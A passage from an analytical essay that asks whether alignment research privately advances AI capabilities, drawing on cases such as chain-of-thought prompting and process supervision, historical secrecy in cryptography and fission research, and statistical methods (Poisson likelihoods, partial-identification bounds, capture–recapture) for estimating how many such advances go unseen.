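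Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind shows how knowledge a researcher withholds can still influence work at another company. In a passage Ngo quotes, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them to work harder on language models. He also reproduced for them a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that a system can learn about the world from text alone.

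If Mallaby's account is right, DeepMind changed direction partly because of knowledge that OpenAI had kept to itself, and nobody had to reveal a technical secret. It is less clear that the knowledge came from alignment research, because although Irving was an alignment researcher, the existence of a large model and the case for language models both concern capabilities.

The same doubt applies to a document that Dario Amodei wrote around 2018, when he ran OpenAI's safety team. In it, he argued for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that computing power and data matter more to AI progress than clever algorithms. According to Ngo, Amodei never released it, although he later led the effort to scale up GPT-3. An idea that a safety researcher kept private may therefore have guided one of the most important projects in the history of AI. The idea soon became public anyway,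 as Rich Sutton published a similar argument in 2019 and in January 2020 OpenAI published its measurements of how performance improves with scale.

Irving has since made a more general claim, when explaining why he left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that technical safety work at the companies improves safety and also "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but was uneasy living with them. Irving did alignment research at two of the three companies, so his opinion carries weight, but he listed no cases and did not distinguish published from unpublished work.

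Rumours can also help a competitor. In the discussion of Anthropic's statement, one commenter believed that news of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI before Claude's release. The commenter gave a probability of about 30 percent that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. Another pointed out that knowing a result is possible is sometimes most of what a competitor needs, though some results also require a clever trick that the competitor would still have to discover. This is speculation, but if a demonstration did influence OpenAI in this way, an unreleased model that Anthropic was using for safety research helped bring about ChatGPT.

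Secret projects at companies can also fail. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had warned about the risks of AGI, started a secretive group there that some colleagues called the "danger team". One of its projects was a large virtual world in which agents would learn intelligence by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's interpretability team

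In April 2023, commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued about whether Anthropic's interpretability researchers were under pressure to help with capabilities. One thought that researchers who are not specifically trying to advance capabilities need not worry much about doing so by accident. Another objected that most interpretability research seemed to come from people who had made no commitment to avoid capabilities work, citing Anthropic, the biggest publisher of such research at the time.

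The first commenter replied that the company was probably doing some work aimed at capabilities, but that its interpretability team was not. The second had found it more reliable to judge the intentions and incentives of a whole organisation than those of one team. They guessed that the team was "under a lot of pressure" to produce insights that would help the rest of the company, and thought claims that a team's goals were completely different from its employer's had a poor track record.

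A third participant would have been somewhat surprised if managers chose the team's projects or set its targets with capabilities in mind. They expected the team to have nearly full autonomy, and the company to influence its work mainly through hiring and culture. The second participant described a subtler pressure: researchers want to produce work that excites the people around them, and at an AI company the most exciting work is closely connected to better models. They doubted that this was the main influence on the team but expected it to be substantial.

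Another person took a position in between. They thought Anthropic would be delighted if interpretability made networks much better understood and no more capable, but that a possible advantage over OpenAI was surely part of the reason for funding it.

Nobody in the exchange named an interpretability finding that Anthropic had used to improve a model, or offered inside evidence that there were none. The milder version of the claim is easy to believe because people at any company care what their colleagues think. But it is very hard to test, because a researcher who has adopted a company's preferences about which problems to work on may not feel any pressure.

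Pressure affects which insights the team finds, but an insight can reach a model without pressure. An interpretability researcher may mention a surprising result over lunch, and a colleague who trains models may then try it. Knowing whether the engineers can read the team's unpublished findings, and how often they act on them, would help more in estimating *u* than knowing how much pressure the team is under. Olah described a review of what Anthropic releases to the public but mentioned no equivalent barrier inside the company.

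The two main disputants also disagreed about how often capability gains come from research with another purpose. One argued that improving the standard training procedure is hard and many people are already trying, so researchers who are not trying will rarely succeed. The other replied that the physicists who studied nuclear fission had not been working on weapons. The first argument is better for small improvements to training, where there is most competition, and the second is better for discoveries that change what people try to build.

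### Process supervision and reasoning models

The most important possible case of private use is the path from OpenAI's work on process supervision to its reasoning models. Process supervision rewards each correct step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. Rewarding steps is attractive for alignment because it encourages a model to reason in ways that people approve of and can check, instead of reaching good results by any means available.

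*Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by OpenAI in May 2023, compared two ways of training a model to pick the best of many solutions that a language model had written to a competition mathematics problem. The model picked a correct solution for 72.4 percent of the problems when trained on final answers, and for 78.2 percent when trained on human judgements of individual steps. OpenAI described the result as good for both alignment and performance, and released 800,000 of the human judgements.

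In that study, the second model only chose among finished solutions, and the researchers did not use the second model's scores to train the first. OpenAI went further with o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It did not disclose whether it rewarded individual steps or just final answers, so the public record does not show whether the alignment idea was used in o1.

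OpenAI's credits for o1 list Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, two of the researchers on the 2023 paper, among the foundational contributors. They would have brought what they had learned about checking a model's reasoning, whatever reward they eventually used. The claim that OpenAI trained o1 with process supervision is an inference.

There are two good reasons to doubt the inference. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on many tests. DeepSeek had trained R1's reasoning mainly with rewards for correct final answers, and listed models that score individual steps among the approaches that had not worked for it. So developers can build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. OpenAI also wrote that it could not train o1's reasoning to follow its policies or please users, because it wanted to read the model's unaltered thoughts.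 This suggests that OpenAI was not rewarding reasoning for winning people's approval, though it could still have rewarded mathematically correct steps.

Alignment work probably contributed something to o1, since the same people moved from one project to the other and the subjects are closely related. The claim that process supervision made o1 possible has much less support. Even if it were true, OpenAI would have concealed only its use of the idea in o1, because it had already published the idea itself. In the earlier formula, this would lower *c*, the chance of public credit, and have no effect on *u*. It is also debatable whether the 2023 paper was alignment research, since a team trying only to improve a model's mathematics could have run the same experiment.

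### Counting the companies' safety papers

Estimating what share of their alignment insights these companies disclose requires knowing how many their researchers have found, but outsiders can count only published papers. The 80 papers in Delaney, Guest and Williams's review come to between two and three a month for the three companies together. If DeepMind alone publishes hundreds of papers a year on all subjects, safety papers are a small share of what the companies publish.

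Anthropic's alignment blog lists 78 entries between April 2022 and July 2026, three of which announce a new team or a fellowship programme rather than research. It has 5 entries from 2022, 6 from 2023, 11 from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 19 from the first seven months of 2026. The list is incomplete because the interpretability team publishes its own series.

The increase does not show that Anthropic has become more open. The company set up the blog partly for research notes and early findings that did not warrant a full publication, so some later entries are work it might not have written up before. It may also have more alignment researchers. If the team's output grew tenfold and its publications sevenfold, the share it disclosed would have fallen.

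We also can't use these counts to work out how many capability insights are missing, because the same published papers could result from very different totals. Suppose that 4 of the 80 papers in the earlier census each contain one capability insight. The companies' alignment researchers would have found 8 in all if the companies withheld half of them, or 40 if the companies withheld 90 percent.

A company could narrow this range without revealing any secrets. Anthropic's formal review must produce decisions, so the company could report each year how many alignment results it reviewed, how many it withheld because of their effect on capabilities, and how many of the withheld results its engineers used. The last number would be the most useful for estimating *u*, and probably the one a company would least want to publish.

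## What rediscovery and later disclosure reveal

Outsiders can learn something about hidden insights because somebody else may find the same idea and publish it, or the people who kept it secret may eventually describe it.

### The rediscovery argument

Far more people work on AI capabilities than on alignment, so if an alignment researcher can find an idea easily, a capability researcher will probably find it soon and publish it under another name. The alignment researcher's silence then only delays the idea, and the public record does not connect it with alignment research.

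Suppose capability researchers as a group would take a year on average to find a particular idea, and alignment researchers, with a fiftieth of the people, would take fifty. If the chance of discovery stays constant over time, an alignment researcher who finds the idea first and says nothing delays it by a year on average. This adds one to *N*, the count of insights, but nothing to *M*, the count of advances alignment researchers have caused. Publishing might have added one to *M*, but developers would have had the idea only a year sooner on average. *M* therefore exaggerates the effect of ideas that other people were about to find.

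Independent discoveries of the same thing are common in the history of science. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Their list doesn't show what share of ideas are found more than once, since it leaves out everything that only one person found.

The argument is weaker for the ideas that alignment researchers find first, because those ideas are not typical. Suppose there are 100 undiscovered ideas, 90 of them like the one above. The other 10 depend on concepts that few people besides alignment researchers use, so either group would take twenty years on average to find a given one. Alignment researchers would be first to about 2 of the 90 ordinary ideas and 5 of the 10 unusual ones. Of the 7 ideas they had a chance to withhold, 5 would stay unknown to everyone else for another twenty years on average.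 The effect doesn't depend on these invented numbers, because a small group that beats a much larger one to an idea probably had some advantage in finding it.

That advantage may be an unusual way of thinking. MIRI's 2017 programme, which its leaders say largely failed, avoided mainstream methods, so other people would be unlikely to come across anything it found. It may also be private data. An interpretability researcher at a frontier company can study model internals that nobody outside the company can see, though researchers at a rival company may find the same thing in their own model.

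### Chain-of-thought prompting

The discovery of chain-of-thought prompting shows that an easy idea can quickly turn up in several places, and that the formal record may preserve little of this. The technique gets a language model to write intermediate steps before it answers. For example, when asked how many tennis balls someone has after starting with 5 and buying 2 cans of 3, the model first writes that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 plus 6 is 11.

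In *NN Inner Monologue*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains why writing out the steps of a problem helps a model solve it. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 90 percent of the time will solve the whole problem only about 59 percent of the time. If writing out the steps raises the success rate for each one to 99 percent, the model will solve the whole problem about 95 percent of the time. Gwern also speculates that a model like GPT-3 has no working memory except its own output, which it has to use to keep track of where it is.

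According to Gwern, early users of GPT-3 discovered the technique in July 2020, some through OpenAI's programming interface and others through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a paid setting that ran on GPT-3. They noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication when asked directly, but could often do it if they wrote a scene in which a fictional character worked through the problem. Gwern's collection of links, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, includes threads from the message board 4chan, two posts by a user called kleptid dated 17 July 2020, and another user's tip to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

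One of these early users, Robertson, posted a more elaborate version the same year in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. He got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by dividing the work between two copies. One copy removed the first number and the other added it to a running total. The model made mistakes, especially when it had to carry a digit. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and thought that any patient person could reproduce his results in about an hour. Several readers tried and had trouble, including one with a paid account who got increasingly confused replies from the model.

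Formal publication came later. Researchers published a related technique called scratchpads in 2021, and a team at Google named chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The team added eight worked examples to the prompt and tested the effect on several families of models. PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, improved from 17.9 to 58.1 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, according to figures quoted in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima and colleagues, 2022).

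The Google team also investigated why the technique worked. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did about as well as with no steps at all, so extra computation alone did not explain the gain. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either. The technique worked only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The players had shown that the technique could work, but they had not measured any of this.

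Later papers credited Google with chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues listed as their most relevant earlier research a 2017 paper on solving word problems with written explanations, a 2021 paper that extended it, and the scratchpads paper, but not the players. Kojima and colleagues, who found in May 2022 that the instruction "Let's think step by step" works without any examples, cited the Google paper for the technique. By December, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) described chain-of-thought prompting as "proposed by Wei et al.", with scratchpads as a forerunner. The players got credit only in April 2026, when The Atlantic published an article about how 4chan gamers had accidentally invented AI reasoning.

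The players discussed the trick openly for eighteen months before the Google paper, so in the earlier formula they disclosed the insight but got no credit for it (*d* = 1 and *c* = 0). Someone who compiled a history from academic papers would have named the wrong discoverers and given a date more than a year too late. If even public discoveries can be missing from the academic record, the fact that no paper credits an alignment researcher is weak evidence that the researcher found nothing.

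However, being first doesn't mean the players influenced later work. Gwern, who took part in the 2020 discussions, writes that EleutherAI and several academic groups later "rediscovered" the technique (the quotation marks are Gwern's). The citations don't show whether the Google team heard about it from GPT-3 enthusiasts, in which case the players contributed to an advance without credit, or got there from the 2017 work on written explanations, in which case the players were first but made no difference to the paper.

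Most of the players were not doing alignment research, but the idea was connected to it. Robertson's word "amplify" is also the name of an alignment proposal by Paul Christiano, in which copies of a model divide up a difficult task. Gwern's directory also lists the announcement of MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, which in November 2021 offered to pay for stories annotated with a narrator's reasoning, so that researchers could try training models whose thoughts people can read. Both were public before the Google paper. There is no evidence that either influenced it, but they show that people interested in alignment were working on written reasoning before it had a standard name.

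The episode supports the rediscovery argument for ideas of this kind. If an alignment researcher had found chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020 and kept it secret, that would have achieved almost nothing, because hobbyists were finding it within weeks of getting access to GPT-3. Others may also have soon found the discoveries that Connor Leahy says EleutherAI withheld, but he did not name them, so nobody can check. Chain-of-thought prompting was also extremely easy to find for such an important idea, since it required only access to the model and persistence.

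### Two secrets in cryptography

We have to look to other fields for cases where people withheld an idea and later proved they had done so. Cryptography is a useful comparison because its secrets were ideas rather than machines, and academics were working on the same problems in public.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that they could in principle communicate securely without one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decode it. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper intercepted everything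 they sent.

GCHQ kept all three ideas secret until December 1997, but outsiders found them two to six years after GCHQ did, without knowing that anyone had found them before. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of agreeing on a key in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, which is very close to Cocks's method and became one of the most widely used forms of encryption.

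The error in a count based on the open literature would have depended on what was counted. For 27 years, a count of discoveries would have credited GCHQ with none of these ideas, when the correct number was three. A count of the encryption systems that GCHQ's discoveries had improved would also have been zero, but that would have been roughly right. GCHQ appears to have made little or no practical use of the ideas before the academics published, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. According to the journalist Steven Levy, Ellis told Diffie in 1982 that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

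IBM's secret had a larger effect while it was still secret. In the early 1970s the company designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 and banks used for decades. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of an attack that others later called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies the differences between the results. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key.

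The designers chose the lookup tables inside DES to resist this attack, but did not explain their choice. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, described the decision to withhold the explanation in a 1994 article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM had concluded that publishing the design criteria would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would deprive the United States of an advantage. Levy writes that the NSA apparently knew about the technique already, in which case IBM had itself rediscovered it.

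Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found differential cryptanalysis independently and published it in 1990, sixteen years after IBM had it. In the meantime, other designers had to work without knowing about it. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against the attack.

A count from the open literature before 1990 would have found no cipher strengthened against this attack, although DES, the banking industry's standard cipher, had been. DES was public, but the reason for its design was not, and some people even suspected that its unexplained tables hid a weakness for the NSA to exploit. This resembles a frontier company using a finding in a product while withholding the finding itself.

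Biham and Shamir also noticed that DES resisted their attack surprisingly well and that small changes to its tables made it much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about the attack. They could infer this because the full specification of DES was public. Outsiders may be able to make similar inferences from AI models whose weights a company has released, but not from the strongest models, because companies keep those weights secret.

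### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

The physicists who studied nuclear fission are probably the closest precedent for alignment researchers who withhold results, because they kept their findings secret voluntarily, fearing what others might build. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed this attempt at secrecy in *Scientists with a Secret*, a 1976 *Physics Today* article.

In January 1939, German chemists published the first evidence that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission. A neutron can cause the split, and if the split releases more than one new neutron, these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In February, Leo Szilard began asking other physicists not to publish on whether fission releases these extra neutrons. In March, his group and Enrico Fermi's, both at Columbia University, found that it does. They sent their results to a journal but asked it to delay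 publication. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had found the same thing and published it that month, and he declined to join the agreement to withhold results. The Americans then published in April, after about a month of secrecy.

The second attempt was more successful. In 1940 Fermi's measurements showed that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper proposing that ordinary uranium could absorb a neutron and become a new element, now known as plutonium, that would also undergo fission. American journals soon agreed to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. Turner's paper, written in May 1940, appeared in 1946.

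German physicists were looking for the same things. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote a secret report in July 1940 with an idea close to Turner's, about two months after him. But when Walther Bothe measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, he got a figure that was too high, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this error mattered. An equally motivated rival could thus rediscover one hidden idea almost immediately and miss another that needed a delicate measurement. In alignment research, when an insight depends on careful experiments, a rival may likewise try the right thing and wrongly conclude that it fails.

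By 1944, the open literature on nuclear fission was badly misleading. It reported no reactor and no plutonium, although Fermi's team had started the first reactor in December 1942 and factories were about to produce plutonium for a bomb. The physicists who kept these secrets had joined a government project to use them, so their secrecy was more like a frontier AI company's than a small nonprofit's.

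In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. He could infer this because physicists had published so much on fission two years earlier. MIRI's silence is less informative because its 2018 nondisclosure rule covers results of every kind.

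### Wartime patents

Patents provide the best evidence of what usually happens to a withheld idea, which individual cases do not show. During the Second World War, the American patent office placed secrecy orders on about 11,000 applications in areas such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order blocked the patent and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. The government lifted most of the orders at the end of the war, so researchers can study thousands of secrets, including the many that turned out to be unimportant.

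In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross found that secrecy orders were effective at keeping inventions out of public view, but also reduced and delayed the later inventions that built on them. If other inventors had quickly rediscovered the secret inventions, the orders should have made little difference to later invention. Gross's result therefore counts against a strong version of the rediscovery argument, in which secrecy almost never matters for long.

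The evidence from the secrecy orders does not show how many of the missing inventions were lost permanently. Patent citations, a standard way to trace what builds on an invention, are also a poor guide here. An engineer who reinvented a secret device in 1943 could not cite the original, and anyone who built on the engineer's version would cite that instead. Some of the later inventions that seem to be missing could therefore exist but credit the reinvention. The military could also still use the inventions under the orders, and much of that use would not appear in patents.

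The direction of the effect is still useful for the count of capability advances. Withholding an insight seems to reduce what other people do with it, so *M* is lower than it would have been with full publication. Anyone estimating how many capability advances alignment research would cause if researchers published everything therefore can't assume that the withheld ideas have already come out elsewhere.

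### Which secrets become known

The cryptography and fission cases are famous because the secrets were important and somebody eventually released them. Historians don't write about unpublished memos that contained mediocre ideas. Anyone who took these cases as typical would greatly overestimate the value of the average result withheld at an alignment organisation. The patents are a less selective sample, but officials still chose them for their possible military value.

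Released secrets probably also make rediscovery look more common than it is, because an owner has much less reason to keep an idea hidden once outsiders have published it. GCHQ disclosed its work two decades after the academics had published, and Coppersmith's article followed Biham and Shamir's work by four years. If outsiders rediscover 50 of 100 secrets, and the owners eventually reveal 20 of those 50 but only 2 of the others, a historian will know of 22 secrets and find that outsiders rediscovered 91 percent of them, when the true figure is half. The patents avoid most of this problem, because the government lifted the orders when the war ended, whether or not anyone had rediscovered the inventions.

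Later disclosure also depends on records. GCHQ could support its 1997 claim with dated internal papers. Conjecture told its staff to share secrets in conversation rather than in writing where possible, so a former employee who claimed in 2040 to have found a famous technique first might have no proof.

Researchers could solve this problem with little effort and without revealing their insights. A researcher could write down an insight, add random text so that nobody can guess the contents, run the document through a standard program that produces a short code called a hash, and publish only the hash with a date. Others cannot work out the document from the hash, but if the researcher later releases the document, anyone can run the same program and check that the hashes match. This would prove that the researcher had the idea by that date, but it would not prove that nobody had used it, and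 the researcher would still have to choose to reveal it.

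## How large the bias could be

Outsiders can count the visible cases in which alignment research caused a capability advance, but they don't know the visibility rate *p*, the share of all such cases that are visible. A secret insight that nobody used caused no advance, so it does not lower *p*.

The simplest correction is to divide the visible count by *p*. With two visible advances, the estimated total is 4 if *p* is 50 percent, 20 if it is 10 percent and 100 if it is 2 percent. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes the same correction for populations that appear on incomplete lists. The figures for alignment research here and below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

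### What two examples would show

Suppose one person thinks that alignment research has caused about 20 capability advances, and another thinks it has caused about 2. Call the expected true number λ. If advances occur independently and each has the same chance *p* of becoming visible, the number of visible examples, *k*, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp. The probability of seeing exactly *k* examples is

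P(k) = (λp)^k · e^(−λp) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

Suppose outsiders find two examples. If half of all advances become visible, the first person expected them to find 10, and the chance of finding only two would be 0.2 percent if that person's estimate were right. The second person expected them to find one, and under that estimate the chance of finding two would be 18 percent. The evidence therefore favours the lower estimate by about 81 to 1. But if only a tenth of advances become visible, the first person expected two examples and the second expected 0.2. The chances of finding two are then 27 percent and 1.6 percent, which favours the higher estimate by 16.5 to 1.

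Dividing one probability by the other gives a ratio of 100·e^(−18p) in favour of 20 advances. The ratio equals 1 when *p* is about 0.26, so the same two examples favour 20 advances if *p* is lower than that and the alternative if *p* is higher. The table gives the ratio for other cases.

| Visibility rate | No visible examples | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 8,100 | 1 to 810 | 1 to 81 |
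| 25% | 1 to 90 | 1 to 9 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 6 | 1.7 to 1 | 16.5 to 1 |
| 2% | 1 to 1.4 | 7 to 1 | 70 to 1 |

These ratios measure how much the evidence should change someone's view, so the conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who began by thinking the lower number ten times as likely as the higher one would favour the higher one by only 1.7 to 1 after seeing two examples with a visibility rate of 10 percent.

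Private use can easily make a difference of this size. In the earlier example with 40 insights, it lowered the visible share of advances from 50 to 20 percent. With two visible examples, that changes the ratio from 81:1 against the higher number to 2.7:1 in favour of it.

People who don't know *p* can average over the possibilities. If 50 percent and 10 percent seem equally likely, the two examples favour 50 percent by only 1.4 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Collecting the examples more carefully would not solve this, because the expected count depends only on λ multiplied by *p*. For example, the expected count is two whether there are twenty advances with a tenth visible or four with half visible. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, describe the general problem as estimating two unknowns from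 one data point.

Arguments about individual entries matter too, because each additional example multiplies the ratio by ten. H3 and Hyena both drew on the induction heads paper, so they are not independent. If we treat them as one example and have no others, the ratio at a 10 percent visibility rate falls from 16.5 to 1.7. False entries also weaken the evidence. If we expect the list to contain one false entry on average, whatever the true number of advances, two entries at the same visibility rate favour neither side.

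### An empty record and the charge of unfalsifiability

Critics can object that appeals to secrecy are unfalsifiable. If known examples count as evidence that alignment research advances capabilities, and a lack of examples counts only as evidence that people are hiding them, no record could count against the claim.

In the model, if no advances are visible, the likelihood ratio for 20 advances over 2 is e^(−18p), where p is the fraction of advances that become visible. The ratio is about 1 to 6 when p is a tenth and 1 to 1.2 when p is a hundredth. It approaches 1 as secrecy becomes complete, but never exceeds it. Secrecy can therefore make an empty record worthless as evidence against the higher number, but can't make it evidence for that number.

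Suppose someone gives the higher number a 20 percent chance of being right and the lower one an 80 percent chance. After finding no examples, they should lower the 20 percent to about 4 percent if a tenth of advances become visible, or to about 17 percent if a hundredth do. If they believe secrecy is total, they can stay at 20 percent. Going up to 30 percent because the silence seems suspicious would be the mistake that the objection describes.

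The calculation assumes that *p* is the same whichever number is right, but organisations might become more secretive when they find more advances. An empty record would favour 20 advances over 2 only if *p* were less than a tenth as high with 20 as with 2. For example, if 2 percent of advances were visible when there were 20 and 40 percent when there were 2, we would expect 0.4 visible examples with 20 and 0.8 with 2, and finding none would favour 20 by 1.5 to 1.

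Georgy Flyorov made this kind of inference about fission. Anyone who treats an organisation's silence as a sign of discoveries needs some evidence that the silence depends on what the organisation finds.

The claim that hidden advances will eventually surface can also be tested. Staff leave, embargoes expire and companies close, so the visibility rate for an old advance should rise over time. If it rises from 10 to 30 percent over a decade and there are still no examples from the period, the ratio falls from 1 to 6 to about 1 to 220. Someone could avoid this test by saying that hidden advances will never surface, but then the record gives no support to the claim that they exist, and that claim needs some other support.

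The argument from few examples also depends on an assumption about *p*. It is strong if half of all advances become visible and weak if a hundredth do, but people who use it seldom give a figure for *p*.

### When one secret matters more than the rest

So far every advance has counted equally. Suppose alignment researchers have ten insights. They publish nine, each worth 1 on some scale of usefulness for capabilities, and withhold the tenth, which is worth 50. Outsiders can see 90 percent of the insights but only 9/59, or about 15 percent, of their value.

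Conjecture's secrecy rules and Neel Nanda's one exception to openness both select in this direction.

But the hidden 85 percent is potential value. If nobody uses the tenth insight, it has contributed nothing to AI so far, and the nine published ones account for all of alignment research's effect. If one company uses it privately and gets a fifth of the possible benefit, it has contributed 10. The visible share of the actual effect is then 9/19, or 47 percent, assuming that developers have made full use of the other nine.

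Nondisclosure can also distort the count of advances much more than it distorts an estimate of their total effect. RLHF is probably the most important example on record, and its inventors published it. If a published advance is worth 50 and nine hidden ones are worth 1 each, outsiders see a tenth of the advances but 85 percent of the value, so a rough judgement of the total effect would be nearly right. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether important advances are more or less likely to become public than minor ones. Researchers have more reason to be cautious about publishing an important advance, but its importance also makes it harder to hide once it is in a product that millions of people use.

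Rare insights can be absent from the record even without secrecy. If one insight in 50 is very important, a random set of 20 published insights has a 67 percent chance of containing none. A record of 20 minor results is therefore weak evidence that the next 20 will also be minor.

### Limits that need no guess about the secrets

Even without a trusted estimate of *p*, the record limits what the true rate could be. Suppose researchers publish 100 results, 2 of which lead to capability advances, and withhold 100 others. The overall rate must then be between 1 percent (2 in 200), if none of the withheld results led to an advance, and 51 percent (102 in 200), if all of them did.

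The gap of 50 percentage points equals the share of results that researchers withheld. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives this rule for missing data in general. If we assume that the withheld results resemble the published ones, the gap disappears and the overall rate is exactly 2 percent. But the paper warns that such an assumption can greatly reduce credibility. This one would be especially hard to believe, since some researchers withhold results because they look useful for capabilities.

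According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used bounds like these in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave them up because they were often too conservative. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends starting with them, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. Readers can then stop at the first assumption they don't believe. For the 100 withheld results, the assumptions might be added as follows.

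| What we add | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 51% |
| 60 of the withheld results belong to organisations that train no commercial models, and at most 3 of the 60 led to advances through leaks | 1% | 22.5% |
| 30 of the other 40 stayed unpublished for reasons unrelated to capabilities, and led to advances no more often than the published results did | 1% | 7.8% |
| Auditors examine the last 10 and find that 4 led to advances | 3% | 4.8% |

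The third row borrows an idea from *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which examines a survey of HIV in Malawi. The survey lacked some people's test results for reasons unrelated to whether they were infected, such as careless data collection or the person having moved away. Treating those people separately from the rest narrowed the bounds. In alignment research, the equivalent would be results that stayed private because nobody had time to write them up, or because of a blanket rule like MIRI's. Outsiders would need to know the reason for each decision, or at least how many decisions were made for each reason.

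Only the last row raises the lower bound, because it is the only one in which someone examines what researchers withheld. The assumptions in the rows above it limit how large the bias could be, but they can't establish that any hidden advance exists.

Even the first row assumes more than outsiders know. It assumes that we know how many results were withheld, but Conjecture, for one, kept the number of its secret projects secret. If researchers had withheld 900 results, the bounds would be 0.2 and 90 percent. The row also assumes that we know which published results developers used. They may have used some of the other 98 without giving credit, and if we can't rule out any result, the upper bound is 100 percent.

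The second row's assumption about leaks limits only the number of advances that withheld results have already caused, so it does not help in deciding whether the field should publish everything.

### The file-drawer calculation

Psychologists have worried for decades about studies that researchers never report. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Robert Rosenthal (1979) described an extreme case in which no effect exists, journals print the 5 percent of studies that seem to show one by chance, and the other 95 percent stay in file drawers. He proposed calculating how many unpublished studies with no effect on average it would take to make the published finding statistically insignificant. If it would take thousands, the finding looks safe.

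The calculation uses each study's Z score, which measures how far its result is from what we would expect if there were no effect. A score above 1.645 is significant by the usual one-sided standard. If ten published studies had an average score of 2, for example, their combined result would remain significant unless there were also about 138 unpublished studies with an average score of zero.

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, showed that Rosenthal's method fails because it treats unpublished studies as unbiased. He imagined 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, with journals publishing only the 50 that score above 1.645. Those 50 average 2.06, and together they look overwhelmingly convincing. Rosenthal's method implies that it would take about 78 unpublished studies for every published one to cancel the finding. There are only 19 for every published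 one, but they cancel it completely, because publishing the high scores leaves the other 950 studies with an average slightly below zero.

A similar calculation for alignment research would show how many withheld results it would take to change someone's mind. Suppose 2 of 100 published results led to advances, and a funder would reconsider its plans if the overall rate were 10 percent. If the withheld results led to advances at the same 2 percent rate, no number of them would bring the overall rate to 10 percent. If 12 percent of them led to advances, it would take 400. If 30 percent did, it would take 40, and if 60 percent did, 16. The answer depends almost entirely on the rate among withheld results, which we don't know.

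Alignment researchers leave failed projects unpublished, as other researchers do, and they also withhold results they consider hazardous. Few of the failed projects would have helped capabilities, so counting them would probably lower the share of projects that led to advances. Counting the hazardous results would raise it. The number of advances could only go up, because failed projects don't affect it and any hidden cases would add to it.

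### Comparing two lists

Ecologists and human rights researchers compare incomplete lists to estimate how many cases they have missed, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose one person finds 6 visible examples by reading forum discussions, and another finds 5 by searching the references in capability papers. Three examples are on both lists, so the second person found half of the first person's examples. If the second person also found half of all the examples, the total is 10. The two lists contain 8 different examples, so 2 are missing from both.

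In general, if two lists have *A* and *B* entries and share *M*, the estimated total is A × B / M. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses such methods to estimate deaths in wars, gives four conditions for the formula. The set of cases must not change during data collection, and entries must be matched correctly across lists. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other.

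Lists of capability advances would probably fail all four. New advances keep occurring, and people could disagree about whether H3 and Hyena are one case or two. A method with a famous name is easier to find than a small change to a training procedure. People who compile these lists also read the same forums and copy each other's examples.

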